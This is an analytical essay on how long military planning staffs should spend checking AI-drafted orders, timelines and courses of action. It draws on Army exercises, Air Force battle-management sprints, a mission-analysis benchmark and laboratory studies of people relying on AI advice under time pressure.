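Some of these errors take longer to find than others. An officer can compare unit names with the list of units in minutes, and can search the division's order for each control measure. Both checks have a definite end. The officer also has to check phase lines against the map and recalculate movement times, because a wrong time often looks reasonable.

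An earlier trial suggests where such timing errors come from. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) describes a weeklong classified wargame in May 2025 in which Army War College staff used Donovan, a planning assistant from Scale AI. When asked for movement times, Donovan produced guesses from its data instead of calculating them. It also could not reason about geography, which made its movement tables even less reliable. The contract did not fund a fix, so the tool did not improve.

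Current models can write and run code, so a staff can have the model call a movement calculator. An officer then has to check only the inputs, such as the route and the speed. The captains don't name the tools they used or say whether any could run calculations, but timing errors were still occurring at Fort Polk almost a year after the Donovan game.

### What a 45-minute error does to a linkup

A linkup is a planned meeting of two friendly forces, often at night and close to the enemy. Suppose one company has to walk nine kilometers to a road junction and meet a second company there at 04:00. It will cover two kilometers an hour over that ground in the dark, so it needs four and a half hours and should leave at 23:30. The AI draft allows three hours and 45 minutes and has the company leave at 00:15.

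The draft looks normal because covering nine kilometers in that time means walking at 2.4 kilometers an hour, an ordinary pace for soldiers on foot. At 04:00 the second company reaches the junction in its vehicles and finds nobody there, because the first company is still a kilometer and a half away. The order also has artillery firing at 04:15 on a wood one kilometer short of the junction. It assumes the first company passed the wood long ago, but the company is there when the firing is due to start.

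If somebody stops the guns in time, the company arrives at 04:45. The two commanders then have 15 minutes, instead of an hour, to coordinate an attack at 05:00. They can attack badly prepared, or attack late and disrupt every other unit working to the same timetable. Arriving 45 minutes early is also dangerous, because the company may meet the other company's lead vehicles before anyone is in place to exchange recognition signals.

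Recalculating the time would have taken an officer perhaps two minutes. Even if only one movement time in twenty were 45 minutes off, checking all twenty would take about 40 minutes and save 45 minutes of waiting, as well as avoiding the danger from the artillery. The walking company's commander might also catch the mistake while planning the route, if the order arrives early enough.

### Why extracted tasks take longer to check

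The draft made from the plans officer's talk was easy to check. Twenty minutes of speech is about 3,000 words, which takes 12 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The officer had explained the plan half an hour earlier, so would probably have noticed a wrong unit or a reversed sequence. Two other officers had also heard the talk.

Such a check shows only that the draft matches what the officers said. If the plans officer misjudged a distance, the order repeats the mistake. An Army order also has sections on subjects such as supply and communications, which a discussion of maneuver may barely touch. If the model fills those in by itself, the officers can't check the text against their memory of the discussion and need to use other sources.

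A list of tasks taken from the division's order is harder to check, because the most serious fault may be a missing task. A checker can find that only by reading the order itself.

Current models often leave out required content. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on mission analysis as US joint headquarters do it. Each model received a packet of ten to twelve invented planning documents and wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words. Planning experts wrote 1,257 pass/fail requirements for the ten scenarios, and another language model graded the briefs against them. The best model met 62 percent of the requirements. Across the main set of models, the briefs included 58 percent of the required points that a single document stated outright and 33 percent of those that a planner would have to infer.

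About 60 percent of the failures were omissions, and under 2 percent were incorrect or unsupported statements. Each brief also made three to five mistakes from a separate list, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. In one case, a table in the documents named seven partner governments. The brief cited that table three times but wrote only "willing regional partners". An officer reading the brief would see nothing wrong, but the staff who had to plan with those partners would not have their names.

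The packets ran from 36,000 to 243,000 characters, or roughly 6,000 to 40,000 words. One officer would need from 24 minutes to 2 hours 42 minutes just to read one. If the division's order at Fort Polk was near the top of that range, no single person could have read it before the warning order went out. Six sections splitting it equally would each need 27 minutes, which fits within the captains' hour but would take up nearly all of Bell's half hour.

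Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human-written briefs for comparison, so MA-Bench does not show that people do better than the models. Its word limit also forced the models to leave out some things they would otherwise have included. The captains believe that AI extraction was faster and less error-prone than scanning the order by hand, and they may be right, since tired officers also miss tasks. But even if the AI's list is better than a human's, a staff has to check the source to find the tasks it left out.

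All four kinds of error on the captains' list are mistakes in the text, and none is an omission. The section chiefs probably caught only the errors that a reader could see in the draft. The brigade's tools may have left out nothing important, but the benchmark makes that doubtful.

### Where a light check was a sound bet

The captains wanted people to validate everything the AI produced, and proposed naming a validator for each type of product. Their proposal doesn't settle how long each validator should spend. The table gives a judgment for each of the five uses, based on the effort of checking and the harm from a missed error.

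| AI output | Light check that is enough for most of it | Part that needs more |
|---|---|---|
| Questions for the synchronization meeting | None before the meeting | None, unless the staff takes them for a complete list of risks |
| Order drafted from the spoken plan | One reading by the officer who gave the talk | Names, times, grid references, and text that nobody dictated |
| First warning order | Type of operation, place, timeline and tasks for the battalions | The full list of tasks, which can wait a few hours |
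| Mission analysis draft | Background paragraphs | Tasks, limits and assumptions, checked against the division's order |
| Revised timelines and tables | The lines that changed | Movement times, and any time that several units share |

The questions carry the least risk, because officers drop a silly one within seconds and a good one may expose a gap in the plan.

The case for a complete reading before the warning order goes out is less clear. Battalions start acting on the warning order at once, but it is provisional, and it would lose much of its value if the staff first spent nearly three hours reading the division's order in full. A staff can reasonably check the few items that battalions will act on first, send the warning order, and keep reading. This is sound only if somebody finishes reading the division's order before mission analysis ends and a later order corrects any omissions.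 If the staff treats the AI's list as finished once the warning order is out, nobody will look for the missing tasks again.

Revised timelines carry a different risk because an officer who checked the first version carefully may only glance at the sixth. Checking only the changed lines saves time if software marks every change. A model that rewrites the whole table can alter a line nobody asked it to change, so the staff should use software to compare the versions instead of relying on the model's summary of its changes.

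### What the account cannot show

Lajeunesse and colleagues don't report the number of errors or drafts, so readers can't calculate an error rate. They also don't report how long the section chiefs spent checking, though the 23 hours include whatever checking took place. There was no comparison staff working without AI, so the time saved by AI drafting is unknown.

The captains also don't say how many errors got through. They write that catching the errors "reflected training and discipline, not luck", but supporting that claim would require some evidence about the errors the section chiefs missed. That evidence could have come from the exercise, for example from later orders that corrected earlier ones or from questions that battalions sent back.

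A brigade could also have two officers check the same draft separately to estimate how many errors they missed. If one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 of them are the same, the draft probably contains about 15 (12 × 10 ÷ 8). Together the officers have found 14, so about one remains. The estimate is too low when both officers overlook the same kind of error. For example, if a task is missing from the draft and both officers read only the draft, neither will notice.

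The captains also ran the trial they describe, and Lajeunesse was the brigade's innovation officer. They are frank about the failures, which makes the list of errors more credible than the claims about speed. Neither they nor Bell cites an assessment by the training center's observers.

### Checking times in staff-college trials

The Army's Command and General Staff College has run trials with a comparison group. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes 14 students who did a mission analysis in about five hours, while two others using AI agents took two hours, half of which they spent setting up the agents. The first group's work took about 70 person-hours and the AI team's took four. The article rated the AI team's briefing as 60 percent equivalent to the human one, or 90 percent when it excluded slides that depended on maps and other graphics. The AI team's briefing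 also lacked some content, such as risk assessments, because the students' instructions to the agents had gaps.

The two hours include no separate time for checking. If a review took 27 percent as long as doing the work by hand, as in OpenAI's civilian GDPval test, it would add about an hour and 20 minutes. The AI team would still finish well ahead of the other students, but it would then have to draw the maps and add what was missing.

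*AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports how long officers spent checking AI output in a wargame at the college on November 12, 2025. Two groups of 16 students using AI completed nine turns in under three hours, while groups without AI managed one or two. After each turn, the AI returned 800 to 1,200 words on losses, positions and supplies, and officers met for 60 to 90 seconds to validate them. Turns lasted 15 to 25 minutes, so validation took between 4 and 10 percent of each turn.

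In 90 seconds a person can read about 375 words, so nobody read the whole text during the meeting. The officers still corrected loss estimates that were too optimistic and raised the enemy's lethality when the model underestimated missile salvos. They had tables of hit probabilities to compare with, and they knew that the model tended to favor their own side. A short check can find many errors when the checkers have a reference and know the model's weakness. However, the write-up doesn't count the errors the officers missed, and a mistake in a classroom game has few consequences. The AI also found a fuel shortage that the students planning supply had missed.

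In another of the college's wargames, the staff doubted an AI result in which three friendly companies held down more than five enemy companies and kept 75 percent of their strength. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) recounts that the staff asked for the reasoning and learned that the result followed from the model's inputs, which included full air and artillery support, while they had unconsciously assumed much less. They ran the turn again with weaker support, and friendly strength fell to between 55 and 70 percent.

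The write-up concludes that the AI's logic was sound. The reruns show that its answer depended on support in a sensible way, but not that 75 percent was correct, because the same model produced all the figures. The check was still useful because it exposed an assumption in the staff's own thinking. Counting only the errors found in the draft would make the time spent on the check look wasted.

### Who does the checking, and what happens after they find a flaw

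At Fort Polk, section chiefs checked work in their own fields, whereas planners at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College tended to use AI where they knew less. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) reports on four planning exercises in 2024–2025 in which a few students had access to a language model. Surveys and the vendor's usage data showed that they used it mostly early, especially in mission analysis, and more often outside their own specialty. An artillery officer, for example, was much keener to use it when playing a supply or information planner. Within their specialty, students often found its answers redundant.

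Chapa and Cantu did not measure time saved or time spent checking. But the pattern affects how long checking takes, because an artillery officer needs longer than a supply officer to find a mistake in a supply estimate. AI probably saves the most drafting time when officers work outside their specialty like this. A staff can let anyone draft and have the specialist check, provided the specialist is awake and has time.

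*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) opens with a fictional scene in which an officer has 60 seconds to approve a strike that an AI recommends. The scene is a warning and isn't evidence of how staffs behave. The article also describes two real exercises with Donovan in July 2025.

In a crisis exercise on July 1, students wrote policy proposals on a Chinese cyberattack, and neither they nor the AI mentioned Taiwan. The scenario documents didn't mention it either, so checking the output against them would not have exposed the omission. The facilitator noticed it from experience. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as proof that the model cannot reason beyond its data, though the students missed it too.

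The July 18 game concerned the Pacific. A team of officers on an Army staff course asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed it. The plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources, and the team worked from it for 30 minutes before noticing. Checking the plan against the list of available forces at the start might have taken a few minutes. Even after the flaw was clear, one officer defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

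Their evidence, which they call anecdotal, comes from one team using GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Still, it exposes the cost model's assumption that an error is repaired once somebody finds it. If a team keeps defending the draft, the minutes spent checking save nothing until someone with enough authority changes the plan.

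## The Air Force's timed contests between planners and AI tools

The Army and Marine Corps trials produced almost no figures on error rates. The U.S. Air Force has published a few from its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), which are timed experiments in Las Vegas. In each sprint, several teams of programmers spend about two weeks writing planning software, and military crews work on simulated problems with and without it.

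Most of the crew members are air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. Their COAs are much smaller than a brigade's. A COA might consist of a bomber to strike a target, another aircraft to jam a radar on the way, and a tanker to refuel both. The crew has minutes to put it together. The sprints are therefore a better guide to quick decisions during an operation than to an order that a staff writes over 24 hours.

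### Who took part, and how they scored the plans

DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* reports that the Air Force has divided command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management. Each of the three sprints in 2025 dealt with one of those 13 decisions.

DASH-1, held in April, focused on deciding which actions are possible, permissible and desirable for an object such as a target or a unit that needs rescue. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, counts four company teams and one military team. American and Canadian battle managers first ran a scenario with their usual equipment, then a similar one with the new software. With the software, decisions took a seventh of the time on average, and it generated three times as many valid solutions.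 Some of the speed gain may have come from practice, because the crews worked without the software first.

The task in DASH-2, in July, was to choose the best weapon for a target. In DASH-3, in September, it was to build a whole course of action (COA). Each had six company teams and one from the Air Force's battle laboratory.

Henley, who works in Air Force public affairs, uses "valid" and "viable" in the releases without defining them. A research unit, the 711th Human Performance Wing, collected data on the crews' performance and workload, but Henley doesn't say who judged the plans or whether the judges knew which ones came from software. Henley also doesn't say how the judges treated a plan with a small flaw. This matters for estimating how long checking takes, because making one change to a plan is much faster than replacing it.

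### How far the tools used language models

Nobody has published a description of the tools that would show whether they used language models to write the plans. The Air Force asked for the companies to remain anonymous, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. In DASH-2, the software read each tasking order as it came in and returned a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons for the ranking. Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, or about 1.7 a second. That pace suggests the tools calculated combinations of aircraft and weapons rather than having a language model write out each plan.

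Some teams may also have used language models, perhaps to read the documents. One company participant in DASH-1 spoke of "agentic AI", which usually means language models that carry out tasks on their own. After DASH-3, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team in charge of the sprints, mentioned the risk of using language models that don't know military jargon.

A staff therefore can't apply an error rate from DASH to a supply estimate drafted by a language model. The two kinds of software also tend to fail differently. A program that calculates from tables makes the same mistake whenever the same conditions recur, so its programmers can fix it permanently once someone reports it. In DASH-2, a single change to one company's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

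### DASH-2: equal accuracy and many more wrong plans

Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on Ohlund's team, gave reporters the best-known figures from DASH-2. He said the AI tools generated 10 COAs in about 8 seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). Breaking Defense calculated that the tools produced 400 times as many COAs per minute.

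Other figures from the same sprint don't match. Going from 16 minutes to 8 seconds is a 120-fold gain, but Ohlund put it at sixteen-fold. One battle manager recalled that the unaided process took about 10 minutes. The officials were probably measuring different things. Without definitions, the numbers support only the conclusion that the software was far faster.

Accounts of the AI's accuracy also seem to conflict. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that accuracy was "on par with human performance". But Claude told reporters that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives an example in which the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud, where such a sensor works badly.

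Both statements can be true, because people also make plans that don't work. Suppose 30 percent of plans fail, whether people or software make them. The crew's three COAs would include about one bad plan and two good ones, and the software's ten would include three bad and seven good. The software gives the crew more good plans to choose from, which helps as long as somebody can recognize the bad ones.

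The cloud error would have been hard to recognize from the plan alone. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the battle laboratory, explains in DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* that the software got some answers wrong because the Air Force had not given it any weather data. Comparing the plan with the software's inputs would therefore have revealed no contradiction. To catch the error, a checker had to think of the weather unprompted, as battle managers normally do.

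### Checking thousands of options

Checking ten COAs at one minute each takes ten minutes, and the crew still finishes about six minutes before a crew that plans by hand. At the same rate, checking 6,000 solutions would take 100 hours. The software produced them for roughly 20 problems, or about 300 solutions and five hours of checking per problem. Keeping up with this one company's tool would require a hundred officers working without a break.

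But a crew will carry out only a few of the solutions, so it needs to check only those it might use. Checking the solution the software ranked first for each of the 20 problems would take 20 minutes, and checking the top three would take an hour, as long as the experiment lasted.

Checking the top three solutions works well if their errors are independent. With 30 percent of solutions wrong, all three would be wrong for only about 3 percent of problems. But software that ignores clouds may rank three infrared weapons at the top, so that all three solutions share the same error. In the worst case, all three are wrong for 30 percent of problems. The crew would do better to check the highest-ranked solutions that use different kinds of weapon.

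The ranking can push bad plans up the list. If the software gives infrared weapons the same score in cloud as in clear skies, they will outrank weapons that would hit the target. The top solution may then be wrong more often than one picked at random, so the tool's average accuracy is a poor guide to how carefully a crew should check the top solution.

Checking what the solutions have in common saves the most time, as it does with estimates that share a source. An officer needs perhaps a minute to ask whether the software takes the weather into account. If it doesn't, a computer can apply a simple rule to all 6,000 solutions in seconds, rejecting any that use infrared weapons under cloud. People still have to think of the rule, which is easier when the software has a narrow job. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran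 the Air Force's battle management programs, argues for restricted uses because operators then have a fairly good intuition about what the results should look like.

Ohlund reasonably argues for generating more options than anyone will use. A bomber can approach a target from several directions, each with its own risks and supporting aircraft, and a spare plan is useful when the situation changes. A crew can leave spare plans unchecked until it needs one, as long as it doesn't confuse them with checked ones.

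### DASH-3: 97 percent against 48

Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in DASH-3 the software generated courses of action in under a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. The American, Canadian and British personnel typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met the same standard.

Ohlund added several caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organizers deliberately chose problems outside the crews' normal training, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship, and gave the crews an hour. They also put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no electronic warfare experience. The real networks and performance data are secret, so everyone worked with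 unfamiliar substitutes.

People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including tables of how likely each missile or jammer was to succeed. The people often forgot or misremembered it under pressure. The company behind the 97 percent figure had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The "under a minute" figure doesn't include that work. A staff that receives a new order at short notice would have to do the same preparation first or accept worse results.

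Weather played a smaller part than it would in a real operation because the simulation could not fully include it. People announced events such as airfield closures manually. Finney told SIGNAL Media, in *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, that weather was a key focus of DASH-3, whereas Ohlund said it was not a primary one. Either way, the 97 percent figure probably reflects few of the weather errors that spoiled plans in DASH-2.

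The two percentages also compare the best tool with human planners in general. The Air Force has not published the average tool's score or the best crew's. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

### Comparing plans made under the same clock

Despite these caveats, the crews' 48 percent is a better baseline for judging unchecked AI work than the one people often use, a careful plan that nobody had time to make. Suppose a target will move in 20 minutes. If the crew rejects an AI plan because nobody has checked it, it has to use a plan that it made itself in 19 minutes and has no time to check either. By the DASH-3 figures, the crew's own plan has a 52 percent chance of failing, compared with 3 percent for the best tool's, so even a tool that was wrong 30 percent of the time would be the better choice.

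The crew could also take the AI plan after one minute and spend the other 18 checking it. If the average time to find an error, κ, is 5 minutes, an 18-minute check finds 97 percent of errors. Even the tool with a 30 percent error rate would then leave an error in fewer than one plan in a hundred. The DASH-3 result is therefore a strong argument against planning by hand in such a case, but a much weaker one for skipping the check.

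That calculation assumes the checkers can recognize an error when they see one. In DASH-3, the checkers would have been the same people whose own plans failed about half the time. An airman who doesn't know how far a jammer reaches won't notice that a plan uses one from too far away, even with 18 minutes to look. If a crew can recognize only half the kinds of error that occur, checking reduces a 30 percent error rate to about 15 percent, and further checking hardly helps. A table of ranges would help more than extra time, because the crew could look up what it doesn't know.

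The comparison also depends on how much time the staff has. A brigade staff with 24 hours and a familiar mission should compare an AI draft with what it could write itself in 24 hours, but DASH doesn't provide an error rate for that. Staffs could get one by scoring their own past work under several deadlines, using judges who don't know which drafts came from AI. Without it, they can't compare the AI's error rate with their own.

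### How much checking the plans deserve

The table shows the cost model's results for the DASH plans at two values of λ, the weight given to each planning minute. As before, κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600.

| Plan | Error rate | Best check at λ = 1 | Best check at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best tool in DASH-3 | 3% | 6.3 min | none |
| DASH-2 tool before its fix | 30% | 17.8 min | 10.6 min |
| Human plan in DASH-3 | 52% | 20.6 min | 13.4 min |

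When λ is 4, the break-even error rate is 3.6 percent. The best tool's error rate is just below that, so the crew should send out its plans unread. The crew should still spend almost 11 minutes checking the weaker tool's plans.

The human plans deserve the longest check, which may seem odd to staffs used to questioning software and trusting colleagues. The formula depends only on how often a plan is wrong and what the error would do. However, a colleague can explain the reasoning behind a plan, which may make errors quicker to find.

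The result for the best tool depends heavily on the assumed harm and error rate. If a failed plan did ten times as much harm, raising c from 600 to 6,000 minutes, the best check for a plan with a 3 percent error rate would take 11 minutes even at λ = 4. An air strike that fails can easily do more harm than ten hours of lost work. If c stayed at 600 but the true error rate were 10 percent, the best check would take about five minutes.

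### Why the best of six tools looks better than it is

A tool that scored 97 percent could quite possibly have a true error rate of 10 percent. Suppose all six companies' tools produced a bad plan 10 percent of the time, and the judges scored 30 plans from each. Some tools would score higher than others by chance. Any given tool would have an 18 percent chance of making at most one mistake, which is a score of about 97 percent or higher. The chance that at least one of the six would do so is 70 percent.

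With 300 plans per tool, a tool with a true success rate of 90 percent would almost never score 97 percent by luck. The Air Force has not published how many plans the judges scored, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the result is luck. Lijo describes the same problem, known as the winner's curse, in claims about which tasks a model handles reliably. In one of Lijo's simulations, an AI had an 80 percent chance of doing each task correctly. On the tasks where it happened to get at least nine of ten attempts right, its measured reliability was 93 percent, but it fell back to 80 percent on new attempts.

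The solution is to choose the winner on one set of problems and measure its performance on another. The 2026 sprints could have served as the second test for the DASH-3 winner, but the published accounts don't trace individual companies' results from one sprint to the next.

Luck is only part of the reason to expect more errors elsewhere. The Air Force picked the DASH-3 companies from a larger number of proposals, according to SIGNAL Media, so even the weakest of them had passed one selection. The DASH programmers could also test their software on similar scenarios and ask battle managers what was missing. A headquarters will usually have whatever tool its service has bought, with data that nobody has cleaned up, and will face some problems that the programmers never saw.

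A staff that wants to skip checks therefore has to measure its own tool first. Lijo calculates that 352 consecutive checked drafts without an error would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the tool's error rate is below the break-even rate for a quiet day. At λ = 4 the break-even rate is higher, so 83 drafts are enough. But a tool with a true error rate of 3 percent would have only an 8 percent chance of producing 83 drafts without an error. Even if the DASH-3 winner is as accurate as its score suggests, it would probably fail this test, and showing that its error rate is below break-even would take a couple of thousand scored plans.

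### The sprints of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger experiment, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH), which joined the decisions from the three earlier sprints into one sequence. According to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, the first tool recommended an action, the next matched weapons to it, and the last added supporting aircraft and other help. Different companies could supply the three tools.

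Errors can build up along such a chain. If each tool is right 97 percent of the time and any mistake ruins the plan, 91 percent of the final plans are good. If each tool is right 90 percent of the time, 73 percent are good. A crew that checks only the final plan may approve a well-built plan for the wrong action, so it makes sense to check the first recommendation before the other tools build on it.

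The Air Force has not published a viability rate for MASH. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said the analysis was still under way but that early trends showed much faster decisions. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, recalled that one tasking had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the software they completed five or six in that time. That is around ten minutes each, though the team had also had a week's practice by then. If the software needed less than a minute, as in DASH-3, people spent most of the ten minutes, presumably reading, choosing and correcting.

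In MASH, the battle managers served as expert evaluators. They looked for flaws in the software's reasoning and reported them to the programmers, who sat directly behind them. The plans improved noticeably in the second week. Few headquarters have that arrangement. An officer at Fort Polk who finds a mistake in an AI-drafted order can correct the order, but usually can't get the tool changed by the next morning.

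The Air Force held another DASH in July 2026, according to a photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that software from the Air Force Research Laboratory assessed each run as it happened and showed the results to the crews and companies. Records like these could indicate how long crews spent on each plan, but Henley gives no error rates or checking times.

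Ohlund also wants future sprints to use ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, where crews weigh one risk against another. Such problems are closer to a commander's real decisions but harder to score. A plan that needs more fuel than the aircraft can carry is wrong, but experienced officers can disagree about whether a risky plan is worth trying. To report an error rate for such risky plans, the Air Force would need several judges for each plan and a measure of how often they agreed.

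## Laboratory experiments on AI advice under time limits

In a laboratory, researchers can measure how often people accept right and wrong AI answers, because they decide when the AI will be wrong. Nobody measured this in the field trials or the Air Force contests. If a deadline makes people accept more of both, they are relying on the AI more, which can be reasonable if it is usually right, but if they accept more wrong answers and fewer right ones, they have become worse at telling the difference.

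Researchers often count every accepted wrong answer as overreliance, which is much broader than systematic overreliance.

### Thirty seconds for a puzzle

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a Wharton School paper, Shaw and Nave (2026) describe three experiments on what they call cognitive surrender, adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Participants solved seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer about half the time and the tempting wrong one otherwise, always with a short explanation.

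The first experiment had 359 participants and no time limit. Participants without the chatbot solved 46 percent of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71 percent when its answer was right and 32 percent when it was wrong. Both figures include puzzles for which they never opened the chatbot. When they opened it, they followed 93 percent of the right answers and 80 percent of the wrong ones.

The 80 percent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people tend to give the same wrong answer without it. The drop in correct answers from 46 to 32 percent is a better measure. Participants opened the chatbot on 53 percent of the puzzles where its answer was wrong. If the whole drop came from those puzzles, participants gave about 27 fewer correct answers for every hundred times they opened it.

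In the second experiment, 485 people could use the chatbot on all but one puzzle, and 228 of them had 30 seconds for each puzzle.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice after opening the chatbot | 80% | 67% |
| Followed wrong advice after opening the chatbot | 75% | 72% |
| Solved the puzzle that had no chatbot | 47% | 33% |

With the timer, people followed fewer of the chatbot's right answers, perhaps because some opened the chatbot and then ran out of time. They did not follow more of its wrong answers. The difference between these two changes was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance.

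Relying on the chatbot made more sense with the timer than without it. Someone who always copied its answer would have been right about half the time, barely better than the 47 percent people managed alone without a time limit but much better than the 33 percent they managed alone in 30 seconds. Under the timer, regular users solved about 42 percent of the puzzles, averaged over right and wrong advice, compared with 34 percent for people who used the chatbot once or never. Without the timer, the two groups did about equally well. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the groups may differ in other ways, but the pattern fits a sensible trade of accuracy for time.

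The timer made people slightly less likely to reject a wrong answer from the chatbot and much less likely to solve the puzzle after rejecting one. Shaw and Nave analyzed all three experiments together, looking at cases where someone had opened the chatbot and received a wrong answer. People rejected it about 24 percent of the time without the timer and 20 percent with it. Of those who rejected it, about three-quarters went on to solve the puzzle without the timer, but fewer than a third did with it. An officer who spends every available minute looking for errors could likewise find one and have no time to fix it.

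### Bonuses, fines and the effort of checking

In the third experiment, 450 people worked without a time limit. About half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. This group was more selective about the chatbot's advice. They rejected 42 percent of its wrong answers, compared with 20 percent in the other group, and followed 92 percent of its right answers, compared with 88 percent.

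Shaw and Nave gave the bonus and the feedback together, so their result doesn't show which one worked. In the cost model, a bonus raises the cost of a missed error, while feedback helps people estimate the error rate. A commander can explain in a minute that errors are serious, but needs records to tell the staff how often drafts are wrong.

It is also unclear why people with the bonus and feedback still accepted 58 percent of the wrong answers. Some could not have solved the puzzle anyway, since this group got 36 percent wrong without the chatbot. People also had few chances to learn from the feedback. The chatbot was available on only six puzzles, and someone who opened it for half of them, roughly the rate in the earlier experiments, would have seen three answers, one or two of them wrong.

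Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the stakes, and tested this in 2023 with an AI that helped people solve mazes. People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when checking was easier or when a correct answer paid more.

Higher stakes do not always help. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People judged each review alone, saw the AI's verdict, and then made a final decision. The AI was right on half of the 24 reviews. A correct decision earned a 50-cent bonus. For a third of the reviews, a wrong decision also cost 80 cents. For another third, people had to decide within 30 seconds to earn the bonus.

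The threat of a fine made people spend 40 percent longer on their first judgment and 10 percent longer on the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Under that threat, people who read an explanation written by ChatGPT accepted correct advice less often and wrong advice more often, while people who saw the AI's key words highlighted in the review accepted correct advice more often and wrong advice no more often.

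Extra effort helped little because the task was hard. In earlier research, people had spotted fake reviews only 55 percent of the time, which is close to guessing. In the cost model, κ, the average time to find an error, is so long here that people find almost nothing in a few more seconds. A commander who threatens officers with consequences for missed errors could likewise make them check for longer without finding more errors, unless they have something to compare the draft with.

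The deadline had a more consistent effect than the fine. Under the deadline, people took 20 seconds instead of 30 and accepted more of the wrong advice. Those who saw an explanation of either kind also accepted less of the correct advice. One participant wrote, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it." The statistical evidence is less clear, because the regression combines the deadline and the fine into a single measure of pressure.

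Haduong and Smith attribute the drop in accuracy under a time limit to rushing, since people finished with an average of ten seconds to spare. But reviews averaged 30 seconds without a limit, so some must have taken longer, and the deadline cut those short. Leaving a margin is also sensible when finishing a second late loses the whole bonus. Accuracy fell only slightly while people worked a third faster, which may have been a reasonable trade-off.

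A trial at Clemson University should test the effect of stakes more directly. *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, a 2026 entry in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a plan for 400 people to count objects with help from an AI that is right two-thirds of the time. Participants earn 25 cents for a correct count and lose 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents for a wrong one, depending on their group.

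From the lowest penalty to the highest, copying the AI every time would earn an average of 12.5, 8.3 or 4.2 cents per task. Somebody who could count correctly 95 percent of the time would earn another 10.6, 14.2 or 17.7 cents by counting instead of copying. If people weigh effort against stakes, they should copy less as the penalty rises. The researchers can test this because they record separately whether participants look at the AI's answer and whether they copy it. The registry entry, last updated on September 15, 2026, lists the trial as ongoing and gives no results. The trial varies the penalty but not the time limit, so it will not show how people respond to a tighter deadline.

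### Whether advice comes before or after a first answer

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) had people prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to the aliens' symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, an acceptable but weaker one 20 percent of the time, and a wrong one 20 percent of the time. Some participants saw the advice together with the puzzle, while others had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing the advice.

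In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes each. About half saw a countdown that recommended 60 seconds per alien but did not enforce that limit. The best medicine scored 1 and the weaker one 0.5. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without the countdown first.

| | Time per puzzle | Accepted wrong or weaker advice | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first | 76 s → 41 s | 41% → 59% | 0.77 → 0.74 |
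| Own answer first | 79 s → 55 s | 36% → 44% | 0.79 → 0.76 |
| No AI | 86 s → 44 s | not applicable | 0.66 → 0.51 |

Under the countdown, people who saw the advice first were much faster and accepted more bad advice, but the timing of the advice hardly mattered without the countdown. Swaroop and colleagues do not report a separate rate for good advice, but scores barely fell, so people probably accepted at least about as much good advice as before.

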